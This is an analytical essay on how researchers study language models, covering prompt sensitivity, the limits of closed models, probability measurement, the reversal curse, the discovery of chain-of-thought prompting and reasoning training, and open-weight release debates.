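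Holtzman and Tan also describe Morris's aim loosely, as making models work like traditional computer programs. She wants to phase out prompts as a way of using AI, mainly in favour of more natural methods such as true conversation, gestures or sketching, with menus for some users. For research, she suggests that journals should ask for the exact prompts, how the researchers came up with them and which ones they discarded, and that researchers might register their prompts before the experiment. Davis had already met part of this standard by publishing every question he ran. Prompt-hacking is a good reason to reject studies that report only the most successful prompt, but honest reporting and a fresh set of questions deal with most of the problem.

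### Whether brittleness is an asset

Researchers call a model brittle when small changes to a prompt greatly change its output. According to Holtzman and Tan, brittleness makes prompt engineering harder but the science of prompting "significantly more potent". They argue that a short prompt leaves a lot unsaid, so the output depends on small cues about who is writing and what should come next. A comma that means nothing to a person might have appeared alongside correct answers to math problems in the training data. A researcher can learn which cues matter by changing such details one at a time.

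This is the weakest of their replies. It works when wording is the subject of the study, but most researchers are studying something else. Suppose a model's accuracy is 10 percentage points higher at decoding a cipher than at encoding it, and incidental wording choices shift accuracy on each task with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one prompt per task, the measured gap has a standard deviation of about 21 points and has the wrong sign about a third of the time. Reducing that standard deviation to 5 points takes about 18 wordings of each task. If the standard deviation from wording were only 5 points, two wordings of each would be enough. A model three times as sensitive to wording therefore requires nine times as many prompts for the same precision.

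Brittleness can also make the findings less useful. If a comma raises accuracy on one question and lowers it on the next, the researcher has learned about two prompts but can't predict the comma's effect on a third. By the measure Holtzman and colleagues proposed, a brittle model has more variation to explain, but a rule that explains it may take much longer to describe.

Researchers could at least test Holtzman and Tan's explanation that models are brittle because prompts leave out context. If it is right, stating the audience, purpose and format should make the output less sensitive to small changes in wording. If that doesn't help, much of the brittleness may be noise.

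Critics also doubt that a finding about one model will carry over to another. Holtzman and Tan reply that several methods have worked across families of large models, including putting examples in the prompt, supplying retrieved documents and asking for intermediate steps. But these methods are already known to transfer, so we can't infer much from them about how often a new finding will. Their stronger point is that repeating a test on several models helps separate a general ability from a quirk of one model.

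### Models that change and hide their parts

A researcher can report every prompt and still be unable to repeat the result, because the model has changed or disappeared. Rogers (2023), in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, argued that researchers can't meaningfully study closed models. She calls a model open if people can download it, run it offline and share it, and if its versions and training data are documented. She counts all other models as closed. She also cites her colleague Sasha Luccioni's point that outsiders can't tell what ChatGPT is actually running.

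Rogers doubts that we learn much from showing that a closed model does or doesn't do something. ChatGPT could play chess, badly, which seems surprising for a language model but would mainly reflect its training data if that data contained a lot of chess. When researchers document a failure, the company can fix those specific cases, which makes the next model harder to examine and may lead users to trust it too much.

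*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed version of the argument, describing three problems with closed models. The versioning problem is that a model can change while keeping its name. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's performance on a test of recognising prime numbers varied by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. The credit assignment problem is that a commercial product may combine the model with web search, filters, a calculator or hidden instructions, so an outsider can't tell which part produced the result. The information restriction problem is that the product usually returns only text, without the probabilities or internal activity behind it.

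How much these problems matter depends on what the researcher wants to establish. The table gives the verdicts of Michaelov and colleagues.

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if its version stays fixed | Yes |
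| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if researchers also get the missing information, such as probabilities | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes, but it may take training data or code as well |

These verdicts allow more exploration than Rogers's claim does, because a closed model is enough to show that an ability or a harmful behaviour exists. Astra's Erdős proofs are a clear example, since Lean can check them even if OpenAI withdraws the model.

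Measurements of a closed model can also be useful if they are dated. Nobody can repeat last year's opinion poll, but it's still a record of what people said at the time, and another pollster could have checked it that week. Michaelov and colleagues recommend reporting the approximate version and date of each test, though they would object to assuming that the result still holds for a later version.

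They advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever the question allows it. Lack of hardware is less of an obstacle now, because companies rent out such models cheaply and the US National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers free access to the internals of widely used ones. But downloading a model doesn't answer Rogers's question about chess, because the weights don't come with a list of the training data. The training data is public for only a few model families, such as Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM.

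Research on an open-weight model also can't show how a different, closed product affects its users. Michaelov and colleagues accept that research on how AI affects people should generally study the systems people use. Rogers goes further and calls independent analysis of commercial systems "strictly necessary". She suggests documenting real harms and studying how people use the products, since a company can't invalidate such findings by fixing the responses to a few prompts.

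The case against closed models is therefore strong for research that compares them or explains their behaviour, but weak for research that shows something is possible or records what a product did on a particular date.

### When the question measures the wrong thing

Even with a fixed model and honest reporting, a prompt may not test what the researcher intends. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". They can check this directly if they have access to the model's probabilities. Otherwise, they have to ask something like "What word is most likely to come next?" To answer that well, the model must also handle a question about language, which is a separate task.

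Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much this matters in three Flan-T5 models, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. For each item, they measured the relevant probabilities directly, then gave the model the same problem in three differently worded prompts.

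The study included four experiments. In one, the models predicted the last word of 384 simple factual sentences and 222 passages from news articles that were too recent to be in the training data. In another, they chose the more plausible ending for 395 sentences, for example whether an archer released an arrow or an interview. The other two used 735 pairs of sentences like "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". One of these prompted the models about each sentence separately, and the other prompted them to choose the better of the two.

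Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5 model, which predicted the last word best when the prompt included an instruction. Direct and prompted results agreed less as the task and the question moved further from next-word prediction. Models that did better than chance on the grammar questions were more accurate when shown both sentences together than when shown one at a time.

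Using only prompts, Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with uncommon constructions and concluded that it lacked understanding even of common words. Hu and Levy warn that such failures aren't conclusive, because a model's probabilities may follow a grammatical rule even when its answers to questions about grammar don't. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion.

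Hu and Levy's experiments used only three kinds of prompt and gave the models no examples to follow. They also left out chat models, because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them, so the study can't show how large the gap is in the systems most people now use. The gap has also become harder to measure. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its remaining GPT-3.5 models. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that still allows this, although some report the probabilities of the tokens they produce.

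Hu and Levy still consider prompting useful for open-ended answers and for questions that are hard to express as a comparison of probabilities, and it lets linguists without much technical training run their own tests. Often the researcher also wants to measure the text a model produces. If the question is whether a model can write a working program, the program is better evidence than the probability of any token in it.

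Their warning matters most when someone takes a wrong answer as proof that a model lacks some knowledge, or trusts a model's description of its own probabilities. A doctor might ask a model how likely its second-choice diagnosis is. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the percentage in the reply may not match the probability the model assigns to that diagnosis.

Outsiders can estimate some hidden probabilities by running a prompt many times and counting the results, but this works badly for unlikely words. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. Leaves would be an unusual filling and water an impossible one, so a model that fits the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water" as the next word. If the two probabilities were 0.1 and 0.001 per cent, "water" would appear about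 once in 100,000 samples, or never if the company's settings exclude very unlikely words. Researchers could instead ask the model which word fits better, but Hu and Levy found that this kind of question is a poor substitute for the probabilities.

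## The case that understanding requires training models

A researcher could record every answer a model gives, with the probability of every token, and still not know why the model gives those answers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, illustrate the problem with the question "Was Joe Biden born in an odd year?" A model may answer correctly by working from his birth date, or because the same question was in its training data. If the answer is wrong, the model may not have learned the date, or it may have been trained on too few questions of this kind to learn how to use the date. More prompts can rule out some of these explanations. In one test of GPT-4, for example, Allen-Zhu and Li used only people whose birth dates the model could give 99 per cent of the time. But they couldn't find out which questions its training data contained.

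The strongest case for training models rests on this gap, because people who train a model choose what it reads.

### Laws in place of observations

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, then at Meta, built a research programme called Physics of Language Models on this idea. He and his colleagues write artificial text, train models on it from scratch, and vary its amount, type, difficulty and format. The abstract of a 2024 conference tutorial, *Physics of Language Models*, contrasts this with benchmarking and gives the aim as "universal laws of all LLMs, not just a specific version like GPT/Llama". The blog post *Physics of Language Models* (2024) raises the practical question behind the programme, which testing GPT-4 alone could not answer: will GPT-6 and Llama 5 make the same simple mistakes as GPT-4 and Llama 3?

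In *The Quest for A Science of Language Models*, Han and Ji (2025) name the approaches to studying language models after older sciences. They call the study of what models do ethology, after the study of animal behaviour. They call the study of a model's components physiology, and the search for general rules, such as how performance grows with scale, physics. They place these approaches on one spectrum and don't treat them as rivals. They also want findings to hold across model sizes, designs and training details. That standard is as hard to meet for someone who has trained only small models on one kind of artificial text as it is for someone who has tested only one commercial model.

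### One failure, found twice

In September 2023, two groups reported the same surprising failure in language models within days of each other. One group worked with existing models and the other trained its own, so comparing their results shows fairly well what each method can establish.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in which a model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded for only 33 per cent. For example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The 33 per cent is generous, because they asked each question ten times and counted a single right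 answer as a success.

Anyone with a chat account can try this. The forum post *How to do your own test of the Reversal Curse* recommends using lesser-known celebrities whose surnames differ from their parents'. The tester should ask the second question in a new conversation, so that the celebrity's name doesn't already appear in it.

The gap can't come from ignorance of the families, since GPT-4 had already identified every parent in the list. It might have come from training that discourages the model from revealing personal information, so Berglund and colleagues also tested Llama-1 models, which had no such training. These too were much better at naming the parent than the child. Still, without GPT-4's training data they could only guess that web pages more often name the celebrity before the parent, and they called their conclusions from this test "somewhat tentative".

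For firmer evidence, they used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new text. They invented facts about imaginary people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote thirty facts with the description first and thirty with the name first, each in 30 paraphrases. Another thirty appeared in both orders, to give the model a chance to learn that order doesn't matter. The table shows how often the largest GPT-3 model then answered correctly.

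| Order of the facts in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50 per cent partly reflects the scoring, because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The models failed the reversed questions whatever the researchers tried, including other model sizes, other training settings and a dataset more than ten times as large. Yet if the prompt contains "A is B", a model can easily infer "B is A". The weakness therefore lies in what models learn from their training text rather than in their grasp of logic.

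This part of the study goes beyond exploration because it is a small controlled training experiment. Outsiders ran it on GPT-3, a closed model, through OpenAI's API, and they couldn't control the model's earlier training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li removed that uncertainty by training a small GPT-2-style model from scratch. They invented 100,000 people and wrote each a six-sentence biography that began with the person's name and gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained the model on all the biographies, then on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. Training on the biographies would cost only a few dollars.

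When the biographies came in several wordings and sentence orders, the model could answer more than 96 per cent of ordinary questions about a person. But when Allen-Zhu and Li gave it all the facts about a person and asked for the name, it was almost never right, even when they asked for only the first name, out of just 400 possible ones. They got almost the same result with models about five times as large and with 5 million people.

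Allen-Zhu and Li then put some facts before the person's name in the biographies, and accuracy improved. This is much better evidence about the cause than the celebrity test, because they knew every sentence in the model's training data and changed the order themselves.

Their experiment also showed that the failure arises in pretraining and isn't a side effect of adding a few facts to a finished model. Fine-tuning GPT-3 could not show this, and Berglund and colleagues had only indirect evidence for it, from a study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated how much individual training examples influence a model's output. In that study, examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than reversed ones.

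However, the experiments with biographies couldn't show that the failure affects models people use. A tiny model trained only on text about imaginary people might behave differently from a commercial one, and researchers had to question GPT-4 to show that a widely used product had a similar weakness. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next one 65.9 per cent of the time but the previous one only 0.8 per cent of the time. According to their slides, *Physics of Language Models*, it could fill in the missing last part of a common Chinese idiom 90.6 per cent of the time, but the missing first part only 17.6 per cent of the time. They treat these tests as illustrations because they don't know what text GPT-4 was trained on.

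### Why the order matters

Berglund and colleagues suggested an explanation based on how models learn. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" makes the model more likely to produce the title after the name. The model never has to predict the name from the title, so nothing strengthens the link in that direction.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) contains a proof of this for a simplified model. Let h(b, a) be the amount by which the score of the correct answer to a reversed question about b exceeds the score of a wrong answer a. If the training text contains facts in the forward order only, then

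h(b, a) = 0 for every wrong answer a.

The correct name ends up exactly as probable as all the others. Berglund and colleagues had found much the same in GPT-3. In one run with the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for a random one (closer to zero is more probable). The difference was not statistically significant in any of the runs.

If the training task is the cause, models trained on a different task should get different results. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in text. On the same reversal task, GLM scored about 80 per cent and Llama scored zero. A modified form of fine-tuning then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

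Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this diagnosis to develop a remedy in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They argue that more web text won't solve the problem on its own, because most facts appear rarely and many will appear in only one order, however much text a company collects.

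*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared training methods on four benchmarks for the reversal curse and then examined the models' internals. The models could reverse facts only when training had made them predict the item that the reversed question asks for. Even then, they seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as separate entries. Correct answers alone could hardly have revealed this, because a model with a single two-way entry would give the same answers.

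These results also limit the law that Allen-Zhu and Li proposed. They wrote that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period", though they acknowledged that text in the reverse order solves the problem. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, report a different model design that overcomes the curse without any reversed text. The law therefore seems to hold for ordinary left-to-right training on facts that appear in one order, which is how most commercial models learn much of what they know, but it doesn't hold for all language models.

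### What current models do

The reversal curse has shrunk but not disappeared. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but not the newest systems of 2026. The study used only prompts to try to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve.

They drew eight answers to each question q and calculated the share that were correct:

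g(q) = c / (c + i)

Here c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect answers. They count a fact as encoded if g(q) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that recreate the original Wikipedia passage. They count it as known only if g(q) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, two in each direction. These definitions are asymmetric in the same way as those of capability and limitation.

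GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they answered without thinking, that is, without first producing intermediate text. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models do worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they have to produce the answer, but not when they can choose it from a list. They conclude that the reversal curse is a retrieval problem, not a lack of knowledge. But the multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. For example, they ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. If Oasis is among the options, a model can start from the name and recall where the band first played, which is the easy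 direction. Thinking may work similarly, if the model lists likely bands and checks each one.

In an example from Allen-Zhu and Li, GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one without having to recall the text backwards. It wrote down the verse number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with the new number.

The behavioural evidence is therefore compatible with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found, but researchers can't use it to tell whether GPT-5 has stored a particular fact in both directions. They would at least need to know the order in which the fact appeared in the training data. However, only testing GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could show that the weakness persists in much larger models and that thinking partly makes up for it.

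### How far an artificial world reaches

A small model can help explain a large one only if it shows the same behaviour. The reversal curse was a convenient subject because it appeared at every size the researchers tried. But training a tiny model that can't prove an Erdős theorem won't explain how GPT-6 Astra does it. The smaller versions of the imaginary Newformer had the same problem.

Small experiments can also lead researchers to claim too much. Allen-Zhu and Li say some of their results hold regardless of model size, but their largest models were only about 5.5 times as large as GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a 2019 model. They also found that a model that could recall people's birth dates had trouble classifying the month as even or odd. After 10,000 training examples, it was right 75.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 94.2 per cent when it stated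 the month first. The slides describe such tasks as "impossible" without this intermediate step. But after 50,000 examples the model reached 95.3 per cent without it, so models can learn the task this way, though very inefficiently.

Artificial text also lacks much of what makes the web useful to a model. In the main experiment's invented biographies, the person's name always comes first, and most of the facts are independent of each other. On the web, a well-known fact appears in many documents and in both orders, which Berglund and colleagues think may hide the reversal curse. The near-zero laboratory scores are therefore weak evidence of how often users will run into the problem, and measuring that requires testing real models on real facts.

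### What open training projects add

Fully open models fill part of the gap between models trained on invented biographies and commercial systems. Their makers train them on real text and publish the text along with the weights. The best-known family for research is Pythia, which the volunteer-founded group EleutherAI released in 2023. EleutherAI trained the models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order. It also saved 154 copies of each model's weights, called checkpoints, at different points in training.

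Matched models are trained on the same text, so researchers can compare sizes without differences in data affecting the result. Checkpoints show when an ability appears. A researcher could search Pythia's training text for facts that occur in only one order, then test every size and checkpoint on them in both directions. Berglund and colleagues suggest the first step, the search, and point to Kandpal and colleagues, who had already located mentions of people and things in the training data of two other open models, GPT-J and Bloom.

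Checkpoints also let researchers change the end of a training run without repeating the beginning. The Pythia paper resumed training partly trained models on text in which feminine pronouns replaced masculine ones. The resulting models showed less gender bias on standard tests, which is evidence that the pronouns in the original data contributed to the bias.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has gone further with its OLMo models. In November 2025 it released OLMo 3, with 7 and 32 billion parameter versions, together with the data, code and checkpoints from several stages of training. Those stages include post-training, so researchers can check whether an ability was there after pretraining or came later. They could also search the data for chess games, to answer the kind of question Rogers asked about ChatGPT. But finding the games would not prove that the model needed them. Proving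 that would require another training run without the games, which few outsiders could afford at 32 billion parameters.

Work on behaviour benefits from open models as well. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that their own approach relies on open models being available.

### Whether to release a large model

EleutherAI's leaders had to defend this kind of openness from the start. In 2021 Connor Leahy, one of the group's founders, argued on its blog that releasing a large model would be good for safety. He wrote that some important safety research requires access to a large pretrained model, which only a few companies had at the time. He also thought keeping EleutherAI's model private would do little to stop well-funded organisations, which could build their own.

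The obvious objection to releasing weights is that everyone else gets the same capability. People can use the weights for fraud or propaganda, fine-tune away the model's refusals, or build a competing product. The publisher can't take the weights back if someone later discovers a danger.

Leahy was right that researchers would use such models. Kandpal and colleagues couldn't have studied GPT-J's training data if it had been secret, and Berglund and colleagues needed Llama-1's weights to check that the curse wasn't limited to OpenAI's models. But the benefit doesn't automatically outweigh the risk, which depends on how much a new release adds to what people can already download. Pythia's largest model adds almost nothing today, while the weights of a leading cyber-capable system could add a lot. Leahy's argument is therefore convincing for models somewhat behind the frontier. It is much less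 convincing for the most capable models, although theirs is the behaviour that small models are least likely to reproduce.

### Training to understand and training to compete

The case for training applies to experiments designed to answer a question, but most of the money spent on training goes to developing models to sell. Allen-Zhu and Li moved a name within a biography and kept the rest of the experiment the same. A company that wants the best model has no reason to change only one thing at a time. It changes the data, the design and the post-training together, and sells the new model if it is better. Its staff may also run careful comparisons, but the company has good reason to keep the results from competitors. The public therefore learns little from this kind of training beyond what people can find out by testing the product.

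Academic incentives don't fully correct this. According to the blog post *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, publishable work must offer either a strong performance gain or a compelling story, which makes it hard to develop a tradition of simply describing what AI systems do. This affects people who train small models to see what happens as much as people who try prompts on large ones.

Companies sometimes train models in order to understand them, and publish what they learn. Four researchers at Meta developed reverse training, and two of the three who ran the study of separate entries were at Google DeepMind. But companies seldom publish how they trained their best products. When GPT-5 answers a reversed question correctly, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI added reversed text to the training data, used some other method or collected more of the web.

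## Abilities found by prompting after a model was trained

According to Holtzman and Tan, people discovered nearly every major ability of language models through prompting. They give three examples. In few-shot learning, a model picks up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt. In chain of thought, it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In constitutional AI, it criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. If Holtzman and Tan are right, developers have repeatedly finished a model without knowing some of the most important things it could do. That would show that exploring models is valuable, but it would show the value of having outsiders do it only if outsiders made the discoveries.

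### Arithmetic in an adventure game

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI let a limited group of people use GPT-3 through its API. Others reached it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose Dragon setting ran on GPT-3. The game continued whatever story the player typed, so a player could easily write a scene in which one character asks another for help with a sum.

OpenAI's paper had found that GPT-3 was bad at multiplication. *NN Inner Monologue* (Gwern, 2021), an essay by a pseudonymous writer who follows the field closely, says that GPT-3 failed most such problems when asked for the answer outright, but that players and API users discovered in July 2020 that it could solve them if they set up a conversation in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

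This story has support from before the idea became famous. Reynolds and McDonell wrote *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) almost a year before Google researchers published the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting. They credit a Twitter user, KaryoKleptid, with using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to break mathematical problems into steps, and Zachary Robertson with similar work. Gwern's bibliography, the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, dates two of KaryoKleptid's posts to 17 July 2020 and lists anonymous 4chan threads from the same year.

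Robertson's own account, *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly* (2020), shows how much the human contributed. He wanted GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers recursively, by taking the first number and adding it to the sum of the rest. He asked the model to explain the two steps, and prompted it again when it explained the first one badly. He then used two conversations, one to return the first item of the list and the other to keep a running total. GPT-3 managed small additions but struggled with large ones. Robertson almost quit several times while looking for prompts that worked.

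A reader who pasted Robertson's opening question into AI Dungeon got a muddled reply. Robertson answered that people probably wouldn't get his exact results unless they copied his conversations word for word. Another commenter worried that such demonstrations make GPT-3 look impressive by hiding the work the human does in the prompt. The objection is fair here because Robertson decided what the steps were and which conversation handled each one. He had shown that GPT-3 could carry out the parts of a calculation under supervision, but not that it could do the whole calculation by itself.

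Training a model to write out its reasoning was also an older idea than GPT-3. In 2017 Ling and colleagues trained a model to produce written explanations along with the answers to algebra problems. Gwern's directory also lists the 2026 *Atlantic* article "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", whose headline is therefore overstated. The players discovered that a model would write useful steps on request although nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

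### Why writing the steps helps

A model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of calculation for each token. To answer immediately, it must solve the whole problem within that amount, but if it writes the steps first, it can use its own text as working memory.

Gwern illustrates the benefit of asking for steps with a simple calculation. Suppose a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then pⁿ. With five steps, that is about 59 per cent when p is 0.90 and about 95 per cent when p is 0.99, so a fairly small improvement in the reliability of each step can make a correct answer much more likely. Gwern guesses that, without asking for steps, the model might have to be more than ten times bigger to achieve the same improvement.

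This explains why steps could help, but it doesn't prove that the model uses the steps it writes. Melanie Mitchell, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) that training models to write chains of thought improves their accuracy, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. Users could find out by prompting that the method worked, but finding out why is harder because any explanation based on outputs alone is uncertain.

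### From a trick to a measurement

In January 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put a few solved problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning written out, then asked a new question. Kojima and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table shows the effect on two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and MultiArith.

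| Study and model | Test | Without steps | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima and colleagues, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima and colleagues, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |

The difference on MultiArith is far too large to come from trying several wordings and reporting the best result. Kojima and colleagues also published results for other wordings. "Let's think about this logically" scored 74.5 per cent, while "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5, slightly worse than adding nothing. The content of the phrase evidently mattered more than its exact words. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from late 2022, reports that written-out examples had also helped with symbolic and commonsense problems.

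AI Dungeon players have a good claim to have found the ability first, and Gwern calls the academic work a rediscovery, which is true of the basic trick. The academics turned it into a result that other people could use and check. A few successful conversations couldn't show how often the trick worked, on which problems or with which models. Wei and colleagues found that it helped large models much more than small ones, which no player could have learned from AI Dungeon alone.

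### From asking for steps to training for them

Developers later trained models to reason step by step without being asked. OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Holtzman and Tan present both as descendants of chain-of-thought prompting, and complain that researchers stopped calling the method prompting once it succeeded.

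The link is plausible, because researchers had learned which behaviour was worth rewarding by asking models to show their work. Training then achieved much more than asking had. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and the required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The prompt had already told the model to write its reasoning first before this training, so the increase came on top of asking for steps.

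Whether such training creates new abilities is disputed. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. With one attempt at each problem, the trained versions did better. With a large number of attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. In those experiments, the training seems mostly to have made the models use abilities they already had more reliably. (The study covers fairly short training runs on models of early 2025 and before, so it may not apply to the longest runs since.)

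This supports the view that a finished model can have far more ability than its first attempt shows. But a user who needs the right answer now would rather have the trained model than a hundred answers from the original, only one of which is correct. Exploration can find abilities that are not yet reliable, and making them reliable often takes training.

Asking a model to reason step by step now adds little if it already does so. In 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the instruction on difficult science questions in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, improved by only about 3 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 3 per cent worse. The answers also took longer. Some models without built-in reasoning still improved by more than 10 per cent on average, though the instruction sometimes made them miss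 questions they would otherwise have got right.

### Who made the discoveries

The table lists the other famous cases, including one from before GPT-3. In 2019, OpenAI researchers found that they could get GPT-2 to summarize a text by adding "TL;DR", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", after it.

| Discovery | Who made it | Whose model they used |
|---|---|---|
| "TL;DR" produces a summary (2019) | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's |
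| Solved examples in the prompt improve results on many tasks (2020) | OpenAI staff | OpenAI's |
| A dialogue gets GPT-3 to do arithmetic in steps (2020) | Players and API users | OpenAI's |
| Worked examples greatly raise mathematics scores (2022) | Google staff | Mainly Google's |
| A short phrase does so without examples (2022) | Researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google | Mainly OpenAI's |
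| A model can revise its answers by written principles, and then learn from the revisions (2022) | Anthropic staff | Anthropic's |

People at large AI companies made or shared in most of these discoveries, so the list is better evidence that exploring existing models is productive than that outsiders can do it. But Kojima's group did much of its work on text-davinci-002, a model from a company where none of them worked. Although two of them were at Google, they were outsiders to that model. They couldn't have retrained it, and their work didn't require them to.

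The list is also biased toward well-known discoveries. A Google paper with scores on standard benchmarks is much easier to find and cite than a 4chan thread, and the arithmetic dialogues might have been lost if enthusiasts hadn't saved them. Nobody knows how many outsiders' discoveries went unsaved or how many discoveries companies kept private.

The claim that nobody planned the ability also fits some examples better than others. Holtzman and Tan call few-shot learning a "delightful side-effect" of making models larger. But by 2020 OpenAI had seen early signs of it in GPT-2, and according to the GPT-3 paper, the company trained the larger model partly to test whether the ability would grow with size. Anthropic found through prompting that a model's ability to criticise text was useful, and Constitutional AI relies on that ability, but the method's results also come from training the model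 on the revised answers. Of these examples, step-by-step arithmetic in GPT-3 is the clearest surprise.

Outsiders also corrected what OpenAI had reported about few-shot learning. Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 translate French sentences into English and scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a reference. For the version they believed had 13 billion parameters, OpenAI's prompt scored 18.7 with no examples and 27.9 with ten. A simpler prompt, with only the labels "French:" and "English:", scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6. In the outputs, GPT-3 sometimes continued the example as if it were the beginning of a story.

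Reynolds and McDonell concluded that examples mainly indicate which of its existing abilities a model should use, and that the model learns little from them. Their results show that OpenAI had underestimated what GPT-3 could do without examples, but not that examples are unnecessary. OpenAI had reported a score of 38.3 with 64 examples, higher than anything Reynolds and McDonell got from this version, and limits on the API prevented them from repeating that test. They also studied only one translation task in detail, which is too little to establish a general theory of how prompts work.

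### An independent researcher beats the standalone models

The early discoveries came when hardly anyone had explored large models, so outsiders might have had more to find then than they do now. More recently, *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Johan Land built as an independent researcher to solve the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a pattern changing according to an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new pattern. Land's system scored 72.9 per cent at $38.99 per puzzle. The best models on their own, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 54.2 and 54.0 per cent.

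Land's system generates possible solutions in three separate ways, treating the puzzle as text, as an image and as a problem for computer code. A model then judges the solutions by comparing all of them, and the reasoning behind them, in one long prompt. This differs from the common method of asking a model many times and choosing its most frequent answer.

The difference matters when a model often repeats the same mistakes. Suppose it finds the right answer to a puzzle 20 per cent of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 35 per cent of the time. The right answer has about an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in ten attempts. But a vote among the attempts will usually choose one of the wrong answers, and adding more attempts makes this more likely. A judge that can recognise good reasoning may pick the right answer even if it appears only once.

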